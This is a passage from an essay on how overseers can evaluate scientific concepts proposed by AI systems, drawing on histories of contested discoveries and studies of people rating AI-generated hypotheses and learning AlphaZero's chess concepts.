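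The two findings could be connected in ways other than private conversations. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, had already described a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases with roles in defence, and a model could learn from papers like it where to look. People could also pass on that knowledge when they set up the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin observed that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Claude might also have influenced the Copenhagen team's finding, if it helped with the analysis that turned up the repeats.

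For an overseer this matters because agreement between an AI system and a human group confirms a concept only to the extent that neither learned it from the other. A simple model shows how quickly doubt about this reduces the value of agreement. Suppose that a human group has proposed a new concept, and that an overseer thinks it equally likely to be sound or spurious. An AI system that has never met the concept would report it with probability a if it is sound and b if it is spurious. Let c be the probability that the system did pick it up from the group, in which case it reports the concept either way. When the system reports it, the odds that the concept is sound are multiplied by

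(c + (1 − c)a) / (c + (1 − c)b).

If a is 20% and b is 2%, an overseer who is certain that the system worked independently sets c to zero. The odds then rise tenfold, and the concept is 91% likely to be sound. With c at 5%, that probability falls to 78%, and with c at 25%, it falls to 60%. A small chance of copying lowers the probability this much because independent rediscovery is rare, so when two parties agree, copying is a serious rival explanation even if it seemed unlikely beforehand.

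Two groups can also make the same mistake without communicating. If both search the same database and it contains a badly assembled genome, both may report the same false pattern.

Doubts about where a concept came from don't weaken all the evidence for it. The RNA that appeared during infection counts in favour of ART whether or not Claude had learned of the repeats from Copenhagen, just as Lavoisier's experiments on the gas were good evidence even though he had heard about the gas from Priestley. An overseer who can't establish that a discovery was independent can ask for a new test. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before 2022, when Mestre first saw the enzymes. If that model flagged the repeats, it could not have learned of them from his team's conversations. Both remedies depend on knowing the concept's history, which is a reason for reviewers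 to ask for a record of it.

### Whether an AI can be a discoverer

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who had been first. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. His argument is close to Kuhn's view, and it applies equally to Mestre's team in Copenhagen if they did not know the function either. The article treats narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few as legitimate scientific work, but criticises AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools, like microscopes.

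A more general objection is that an AI system lacks the abilities a discoverer needs. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman examine three candidates: competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and broad knowledge of the subject. These seem to explain why we don't credit the farmers who dug up the first pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 with a scientific discovery. We do credit the palaeontologists who found the fossil *Tiktaalik* after searching the Canadian Arctic for years for a form between fish and land animals.

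Duede and Friedman argue that a discoverer need not have the expertise to say what a finding means. Their example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, noticed regular bursts in data from a new radio telescope. She could not explain them, so she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. Others worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Hardly anyone denies that she discovered it, and many people thought it unjust that Hewish received a Nobel Prize and she did not. Duede and Friedman propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in what a science knows, as hers did, or bridges one, as AI systems did when they predicted how proteins fold, so on this account an AI system can make discoveries.

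The example is persuasive against the demand for expertise, but it doesn't settle what counts as revealing a gap, since the farmers also brought something unexpected to light. The difference seems to be that Bell Burnell recognised the signal as unlike the rest of her data and pursued it as a scientific question. The agent that flagged ART did something similar when it called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular" and picked out the repeats as unusual. If nobody had noticed the repeats before, Duede and Friedman's account would favour crediting Claude with revealing a gap, but on Kuhn's account the discovery would still be unfinished.

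Duede and Friedman add that calling an AI system a discoverer does not make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes. They also raise the possibility that discovery has a social condition that AI systems fail to meet. Merton's work suggests that this condition could be having a reputation to lose. Claimants in a priority dispute have one, so they produce their notebooks and narrow their claims under questioning, which brings out the facts. Claude has no such scientific reputation at stake. If ART turns out to be several unrelated systems, the six human authors will have to correct the paper.

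## How long acceptance took, and when it was mistaken

Nobody knows yet whether ART will last as a category, or how long biologists will need to decide. In earlier cases, the wait ranged from weeks to decades. Physicists accepted X-rays within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen announcing them at the end of 1895, because many of them owned a suitable tube and could take the photographs themselves. Physicists first detected the neutrino twenty-six years after it was proposed. Scientists have also accepted kinds of things that did not exist, sometimes for years.

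| Proposed kind | First claim | Evidence that did most to settle it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino | 1930 | Detection beside a reactor, 1956 | 26 |
| Archaea | 1977 | First complete genome, 1996 | 19 |
| Prions | 1982 | Mice without the protein's gene stay healthy, 1993 | 11 |
| Quasicrystals | 1982 | Crystals large enough for X-ray work, 1987 | 5 |
| N-rays (spurious) | 1903 | A visitor secretly removes the prism, 1904 | 1½ |
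| Fermi's elements 93 and 94 (spurious) | 1934 | Barium among the products, 1938 | 4½ |
| Polywater (spurious) | 1962 | Impurities in the samples, 1970 | 8 |

The last column is a rough guide, since many specialists made up their minds earlier or later than the date given.

### A symmetry that crystals could not have

On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on sabbatical at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. A crystal scatters electrons into a pattern of sharp spots whose symmetry reflects the arrangement of the atoms. Shechtman's pattern looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a turn. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) reproduces his notebook entry, "10 Fold ???".

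Textbooks defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and such an arrangement cannot have fivefold or tenfold symmetry. Suppose a flat repeating pattern looked the same after a fifth of a turn about certain points. Because the pattern repeats, some pair of those points would be the closest together. Turning each point of that pair a fifth of the way round the other, towards the same side, would give two more centres of fivefold symmetry only 0.38 times as far apart, so the original pair could not have been the closest.

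Crystallographers therefore had good reason to look for another explanation, and the obvious one was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman's colleague John Cahn thought of it at once. In *A celebration of the pioneering work on quasicrystals in France*, Cahn (2014) recalls that he saw only one of the diffraction patterns and dismissed it. By his account, nobody else seems to have been convinced either, and the work stopped for two years. In 1984 Ilan Blech, at the Technion in Israel, devised a model of the atoms that gave a similar pattern. He and Shechtman wrote a paper, which the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected as "boring metallurgy", in Cahn's words.

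Cahn read the rejected manuscript that August and changed his mind. The data already contained evidence against twinning. Cahn (2001) explains in *Quasicrystals* that each crystal in a twin produces its own rows of evenly spaced spots. Shechtman's patterns had no such rows. A new paper with four authors came out that autumn. Five weeks later the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, who had seen a draft of that paper, published a theory of how atoms can be ordered without repeating and still produce sharp spots. They also supplied the name "quasicrystal".

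The best-known opponent was Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel prizes. He proposed that the alloy was a twin of ordinary cubic crystals whose repeating unit contained 1,168 atoms, and put the chance that this unit was wrong at 1 in 10,000. His scheme fitted the data from powdered samples but not the published pattern from a single grain. A few years later he replaced it with a unit of 820 atoms. He was still defending twinning in *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (Pauling, 1991), where he needed a unit of about 12,100 atoms to explain another alloy. Cahn says that American crystallographers stayed out of the field largely because of Pauling's influence, while many elsewhere joined it.

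Other crystallographers objected to the instrument, an electron microscope. They worked out structures with X-rays and, according to *Quasi-periodic materials discovery* (Shechtman, 2012), did not regard the microscope as a tool for that job. The first quasicrystals were a few thousandths of a millimetre across, too small to study individually with X-rays. In 1987 researchers grew larger ones. A team later measured about 1,200 distinct X-ray peaks from one quasicrystal of aluminium, copper and iron, and every peak fitted the forbidden symmetry with a single basic length. By 1992 the International Union of Crystallography had redefined a crystal as any solid with an essentially discrete diffraction pattern.

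Counting the delay from 1982 probably understates it. Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman* notes that other people had come across quasicrystals before Shechtman and had labelled them as twins or "unidentified phases".

### Archaea, prions and the neutrino

Biologists classify animals largely by their anatomy, but bacteria have little anatomy to compare. *The evolution of the tree of life* quotes three microbiologists who said in 1957 that looking for a natural classification of bacteria was "a waste of time". Carl Woese and George Fox compared molecules instead. Every cell has ribosomes, which make its proteins, and every ribosome contains a certain type of RNA. Woese and Fox cut this RNA into fragments and counted how many each pair of organisms shared. In 1977 they reported results for 13 organisms. Some methane-producing microbes, which biologists had taken for bacteria, were no closer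 to bacteria than to plants or yeast.

The New York Times ran the story on its front page the day the news came out. That morning the Nobel laureate Salvador Luria called Ralph Wolfe, a colleague who had worked on the methane producers, and warned him that he would ruin his career unless he distanced himself from "this nonsense". When Wolfe said that the data were in the current issue of the journal, Luria replied that his copy had just arrived. *The discovery of archaea* reprints Wolfe's recollection that scientists distrusted results announced in newspapers and that very few of them knew the RNA method.

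Other kinds of evidence made the method less important. The German microbiologist Otto Kandler found that the cell walls of these organisms lack peptidoglycan, the standard wall material of bacteria, and Wolfram Zillig found that they copy DNA into RNA with unusual enzymes. The original grouping had relied on neither property. Even so, the field grew slowly. *Sulfolobus acidocaldarius, half a century of archaeal research* attributes this to a lack of genetic tools and a lack of interest, since no archaeon is known to cause disease and funders had little reason to pay for the work. In 1996, the first complete genome of an archaeon showed that more than half of its genes resembled nothing in the databases. Meanwhile, the RNA method had become a standard tool. Forterre (2022) points out in *Carl Woese* that it let biologists identify microbes that nobody could grow.

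In the 1990s, Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, still objected to Woese's three top-level groups and wanted two. According to *In defence of the three-domains of life paradigm*, he judged by the form of cells and thought the difference between organisms with and without a cell nucleus mattered more than the difference between archaea and bacteria. This dispute, like the argument about Pluto, is more about classification than about whether something exists, and it has not ended. Many biologists now think that cells with a nucleus descend from an archaeon, which would again leave two top-level groups, though not the two Mayr wanted.

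The objection to prions was more basic. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, proposed that scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, is spread by a protein alone. Every other known infectious agent used DNA or RNA to copy itself. Scrapie also has distinct strains that keep their traits as they pass from animal to animal, which seemed to require genes. Prusiner's evidence was that treatments that destroy proteins made infected tissue less infectious, while treatments that destroy DNA and RNA did not. Sceptics replied that a small or well-protected piece of DNA or RNA could have survived, and some proposed a "virino", a scrap of genetic material wrapped in the host's own protein.

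In 1993 researchers in Zurich tried to infect mice bred without the gene for the protein, and the mice stayed healthy. This persuaded many biologists, and Prusiner received a Nobel Prize in 1997, but the disease might still have been caused by a virus that needed the protein to enter a cell. Ruling that out required making an infectious protein from scratch. Prusiner's group made the protein in bacteria and reported in 2004 that it caused disease in specially bred mice, and in 2010 another group reported the same result in ordinary mice. A few scientists still blame a virus or a bacterium.

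Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in December 1930 to explain energy that seemed to be missing from beta decay. A nucleus that emits an electron in beta decay loses a fixed amount of energy, yet physicists found that the electrons came out with every energy up to a maximum. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays. Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carries off the difference, an idea he called a desperate remedy. By 1934 Enrico Fermi had used the particle in a theory of beta decay that predicted how the electrons' energies are distributed, and Bohr dropped his alternative in 1936.

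Most physicists therefore accepted the neutrino long before anyone detected one. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that neutrinos would pass through almost any amount of matter, and concluded that nobody would ever observe one. They did not foresee nuclear reactors, which emit neutrinos in huge numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines set up a detector beside a reactor in South Carolina. A captured neutrino should produce two flashes of light a few millionths of a second apart. They saw a few such pairs an hour, and fewer when the reactor was off. Until then, physicists had evidence only that something carried off the energy, and they had once had much the same kind of evidence for the ether.

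### Three kinds that did not exist

Fermi also made the most instructive mistake. In 1934 his team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, element 92, and obtained several new radioactive substances. They tested one against the elements from uranium down to lead, element 82, and it matched none of those they tried. It behaved rather like manganese, as they expected of element 93, which the periodic tables of the time placed in the same column. They concluded that they had probably made element 93, and later that they had probably made element 94 too.

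Within months the German chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that Fermi should have compared his substance with every known element, because the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Hardly anyone took her seriously, because physicists believed that a neutron could only chip a small piece off a nucleus, and she offered no experiment. Her reputation had also suffered from an earlier claim to have found element 43, which nobody could confirm. In Berlin, Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann repeated Fermi's work and extended the list of supposed new elements. In December 1938, the same month Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for his new elements, Hahn and Strassmann found that one product they had taken for radium was barium. Barium has only 56 protons, which meant that the uranium nucleus had split.

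Two shared beliefs had misled everyone, one about how nuclei break and the other about where element 93 belongs in the periodic table. Under the unions' present criteria for new elements, which call for a link to a known nucleus, Fermi's panel would have had more evidence to judge than a chemical resemblance.

N-rays were accepted for a shorter time. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, reported a new radiation that made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter. Dozens of people, most of them French, said they saw the effect, and they reported that metals, muscles and nerves emitted the rays. Several well-known physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing, but believers could say that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory, where Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread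 the rays out and reading off their positions in a darkened room. Wood secretly removed the prism, and Blondlot's readings did not change. After Wood described this in *Nature*, physicists outside France lost interest almost at once.

Polywater took longer, because the samples were so small that a proper chemical analysis was hard. In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin described a form of water, condensed in very thin glass or quartz tubes, that was thicker than ordinary water. Boris Derjaguin's laboratory in Moscow took up the work and found that the liquid also boiled at a higher temperature and froze at a lower one. Western laboratories made it too, and in 1969 an American team published an infrared spectrum unlike that of water and proposed that the molecules had joined into a polymer. When Denis Rousseau and others managed a proper chemical analysis, they found sodium, silica and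 other impurities. Rousseau then recorded the spectrum of his own sweat after a game of handball, and it looked much like polywater's. In 1973 Derjaguin conceded that impurities explained the liquid's unusual properties.

For some time, replication exposed none of these errors, because most people who repeated the work used the same method. The Berlin group separated its products by the same chemical reasoning as Fermi, and the French observers judged brightness by eye, as Blondlot did. Different experiments exposed the errors, each designed to test whether something familiar could explain the result: a known element, an observer's expectations, or dirt. Overseers of AI systems can run the same sort of check on a concept they have not yet learned.

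### Papers that slept, and fields after a funeral

Individual cases can't show how common long delays are. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22.4 million papers for ones that hardly anyone cited for years and that then became popular. The papers came from all the sciences and spanned more than a century, and each had at least one citation.

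For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then measured how far the paper fell short of the line in each year between. If c_t is the number of citations in year t and ℓ_t the height of the line, the "beauty coefficient" is

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t),

where the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper that gains two citations a year, every year, has B = 0. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the tenth year after publication has B = 90. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which woke in 2002. The famous 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics woke in 1994.

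Scores ran continuously from low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and "Sleeping Beauties". When the team shuffled the citations at random among physics papers while keeping their order in time, no score exceeded 30, so chance alone does not produce such long delays before recognition. Researchers in another discipline often revived the papers. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field.

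Ke and colleagues, however, measured late popularity, which is not the same as late acceptance. The second paper on their list is a 1958 recipe for making graphitic oxide. Chemists did not dispute it, but few needed it until graphene became fashionable in the 2000s. The sixth is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on the method now called principal component analysis, which statisticians had used for decades without citing him. So the study is good evidence that useful work can take a very long time to become popular, but much weaker evidence that experts resist it.

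It also leaves out papers that never gained recognition. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will become a Sleeping Beauty at about one in a thousand. The histories above are selected in the same way. People remember Shechtman's two lost years because he was right, but most claims that reviewers dismiss as familiar artefacts presumably are artefacts. An overseer should therefore give an AI system's concept no extra credit because experts have rejected it. The list of errors is also biased, since it contains only those that someone exposed.

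Researchers can more easily test whether powerful experts hold a field back. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the life sciences after the deaths of 452 eminent researchers who were still active, at a median age of 61. They used the topics of papers, not citations, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these researchers had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent researchers were still alive.

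After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The increase in outsiders' papers was largest, at about 38%, among those in the top 1% by eventual citations, and there was no increase in the bottom quarter. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from elsewhere. Few of the stars had held positions with control over grants or journals, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered after the death when the star's close collaborators held such positions.

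This is fairly strong evidence that eminent scientists affect which ideas get attention in biomedicine. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending it to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory. Citations can't show that the newcomers were right, since a count of papers in 1904 would have favoured N-rays, which don't exist.

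### Which delays an AI could shorten

The delays had four main causes: scientists lacked an instrument, had no theory in which to place the finding, could repeat the work only slowly, or met resistance from experts. AI could help with all four, but some of these delays also prevent mistakes.

A lack of theory looks like the easiest problem to fix. Much of the mathematics behind quasicrystals existed in 1982. Roger Penrose had published a tiling with fivefold symmetry that never repeats, and that year the crystallographer Alan Mackay showed that it gives a sharp diffraction pattern. Levine and Steinhardt were already working on the idea. A system that reads across disciplines might have quickly brought Mackay's result to Shechtman, and since so many neglected papers are eventually taken up in a different field, there are probably other connections of this kind to find. But a theory can also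 be found for a spurious kind. In 1970 two chemists published quantum-mechanical calculations supporting polywater, and the following year they published new ones against it. If an AI system can produce a respectable theory for almost any finding, having a theory will be weaker evidence that the finding is real.

Supplying a missing instrument mostly means building things. AI can help design a detector, and it could search old records for objects that people filed under the wrong name, such as those "unidentified phases". But Cowan and Reines needed a reactor to detect the neutrino, and analysis in 1934 could not have replaced it.

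A better experiment can sometimes speed up slow replication. Prusiner switched from mice to hamsters, which fall ill sooner, and cut the time for a measurement from about a year to about seventy days. An AI system might suggest such a change, though it could not speed up the disease in a given animal. Proposing a replication by a different method would be even more useful, since repeating the same method did little to reveal the mistakes about N-rays and Fermi's elements.

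Resistance by experts is the hardest to judge, because it protected science in some cases and harmed it in others. The details of an objection matter more than the standing of the person who makes it. Cahn suspected twinning, which the diffraction spots could confirm or rule out. Pauling proposed giant unit cells, which could be tested the same way. An AI system could have compared each explanation with the single-grain pattern within minutes. When Luria called Wolfe, he raised nothing that anyone could test. Overseers lose little by overruling an objection like Luria's, but they should not let an AI system argue them out of one like Cahn's until somebody has looked at the data.

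AI systems could also raise objections, although without prompting, the models that Evans studied never suggested that an effect might be absent. Generating objections would not be enough. Noddack's objection, published in 1934, was correct and specific, and chemists already knew how to test for barium. It still went unanswered for four years because no one was responsible for answering it.

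## Experiments in which people judged or learned an AI's concepts

An overseer has to judge an AI system's proposal before anyone knows the answer, whereas historians can say Noddack had a point because somebody eventually tested for barium. A few experiments have measured how well people make such judgments. In some, people rated ideas that AI systems had produced, and in others they tried to learn a concept from an AI system and apply it to new cases.

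### Rating concepts that nobody has tested

In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models invent scientific concepts from 450 existing ones, 150 each from communications engineering, electromagnetics and AI. The models developed each concept either within its own field or by combining it with another. In one version of the task, a model received only the concept's name and definition. In the other, it had to split the concept into elements, change the most promising ones and reassemble the result. The models produced 32,400 concepts in all. Existing evidence can rarely confirm or refute such inventions, so the team scored them for novelty and plausibility instead of truth.

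A program scored novelty by converting the old and new definitions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring the distance between them. For plausibility, a language model gave each concept two marks out of five, one when prompted to consider how the concept could have developed from the original and one when prompted to consider what might go wrong in practice. The average mark was above 4.3 in every condition with the first prompt, and roughly 2.5 to 3 with the second. The prompts covered different things, but the gap suggests that a model asked to make a case for a concept will usually find one.

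Eight members of the research team then rated a sample of 360 concepts in a blind test, with three people rating each concept from 1 to 5. Yan and colleagues classed a concept as "creative synthesis" if it averaged at least 4 for both novelty and plausibility. Seventeen concepts (4.7%) qualified. Another 64 were novel enough but less plausible, and the team called these "groundless fabrication". About one in five of the concepts rated highly novel were therefore also rated plausible.

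One of the seventeen concepts, "Neural MIMO Networks", was to make the layers of a neural network handle many signals in parallel, as an array of antennas does. It scored 4 for novelty and 4.33 for plausibility. "Quantum Entanglement Communication Codes" scored 5 for novelty but 1 for plausibility, because it relied on entangled particles to send information instantly. Physics rules that out, so an engineer could reject the concept without learning anything new.

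The raters practised together on 25 concepts to align their standards. Their final scores are averages of three ratings, so they do not show how much the raters disagreed, but the classification is clearly sensitive to small changes. When the team raised the plausibility threshold from 4 to 4.5, only six of the seventeen concepts still qualified. Because each score averages three whole-number ratings, one extra point from one rater can raise it from 4.33 to 4.67, above the higher threshold. Of the automatic scores, the language model's plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, but the program's novelty scores had a correlation of only 0.21.

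Yan and colleagues also compared some inventions with published research. They took 20 concepts that combine communications with AI from recent papers, most of them from 2024 or later, and split each concept into its two parents. They gave the parents to a model whose training data ended in September 2021. A second model judged that the first had reinvented 17 of the 20 concepts. However, the first model did not have to work out which parents to combine. The 20 parents from each field can form 400 pairs, and the combinations that matched no published concept averaged 3.23 out of 4 for plausibility. An overseer who looked only at plausibility would have had trouble picking out the 20 that researchers went on to develop.

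Most of these invented concepts are also recombinations of existing ones, the least novel kind. When the team had a language model classify 1,800 concepts from the simpler version of the task, it labelled 87% of them incremental. The raters therefore had an easier job than a chemist encountering the concept of an isotope in 1910.

### What scientists thought of hypotheses from their own papers

Experts on a topic might judge better than a small team of authors. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, give a fuller account of the survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans described. The team used a model to extract the central puzzle from each scientist's recent preprint, withheld the scientist's own hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose answers. Each scientist rated five answers on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true,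 and how willing they would be to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings.

The scientists preferred hypotheses like their own, which they found more probable and more feasible but less novel. In deciding what to pursue, they weighted probability about two and a half times as heavily as novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, though they rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. These habits are reasonable when choosing next year's project, but they would probably have made scientists less willing to pursue the idea of isotopes in 1910.

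The fuller account also qualifies the finding about null hypotheses. The models occasionally proposed that an effect was absent, but much less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

All the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the survey can't separate their opinion of an idea from their opinion of its source. No one tested the hypotheses, so the ratings measure expert opinion rather than accuracy.

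To find out how consistent expert opinion is, Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two submissions to the same conference, independent reviewers preferred the same one 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Suppose that one paper in each pair really is better, and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

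p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61,

which gives p ≈ 0.73. A single reviewer would then choose the worse paper about one time in four. If reviewers share biases, they agree partly for bad reasons, and the true figure is worse. These were ordinary papers, mostly written in the established vocabulary of their fields.

The AI models that Bao and colleagues prompted to rate hypotheses agreed with the scientists weakly at best, with no correlation above 0.35 on any measure. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and they rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One model gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, likewise conclude that even the strongest models fail to judge novelty reliably.

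Bao and colleagues did better by training a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. That would be useful for sorting a long list of hypotheses, but the model learned the scientists' taste, including their preference for the familiar.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Reviewers' opinions are easier to evaluate when somebody carries out the idea. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of those ideas to carry out. Nineteen ideas came from experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on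 their projects and wrote short papers. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of ten:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
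| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, and lower on every measure afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell more, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure in the table except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and if each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

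Novelty scores fell even though carrying out an idea does not change what other people have already published. The second group of reviewers could see in detail what the idea amounted to, while the first group had only a proposal. Scores before the work generally predicted scores after it poorly. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

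Models in late 2026 are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the fall may be out of date, although Kong and colleagues still report that generated ideas often get weaker when someone implements them. The finding about reviewers depends less on the model. The reviewers were experts reading about their own field in familiar terms, but they could not tell from the proposals which ones would work, and a hundred hours of work revealed much more.

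### Finding a chess concept inside a network

Researchers can also teach people an AI's concept and test whether they can use it. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its neural network, though it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that human players lacked.

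When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a position contains more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They first selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves, because any concept that explained the stronger version's choice was likely to be advanced.

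AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring a tree of moves and replies, then settles on one line of play. For each position, the team compared the line it chose with lines it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those at the same point in a rejected line. The team looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries. The conditions require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, so the direction uses few of the network's units. The problem is convex, so it has no false minimum where a computer could get stuck. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so a working version must require the chosen line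 to outscore the rejected one by some margin.

Suppose a layer had only two units, with activations (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected one, v has to satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0.5, 0), in which only the first unit accounts for the choice. The layer that the team studied most had 16,384 units.

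The team checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that vectors representing which pieces were on the board satisfied the conditions in 99% of new comparisons. Vectors for measures taken from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, did so in 76%.

A vector that explains one choice may apply to no other position, or may describe something every player knows, so the team filtered the candidates twice. The first filter tested whether each candidate could be taught to another program. For each one, the team collected other positions where the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, from a point in training when it chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. The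 team trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Students who studied positions that illustrated a concept improved more on that concept than students who studied random positions. The first group also improved more on random positions, so they had learned something beyond the concept.

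The second filter was for novelty. The team fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked. The team then reconstructed each concept's vector from the k leading directions of each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would remain.

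The novelty filter compares what happens in games, which differs slightly from what players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get to play it because their opponents avoid it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

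| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a poor trade. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The grandmaster called a key move in a similar plan "not natural".

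All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing at least eight rises among the ten concepts whose scores changed.

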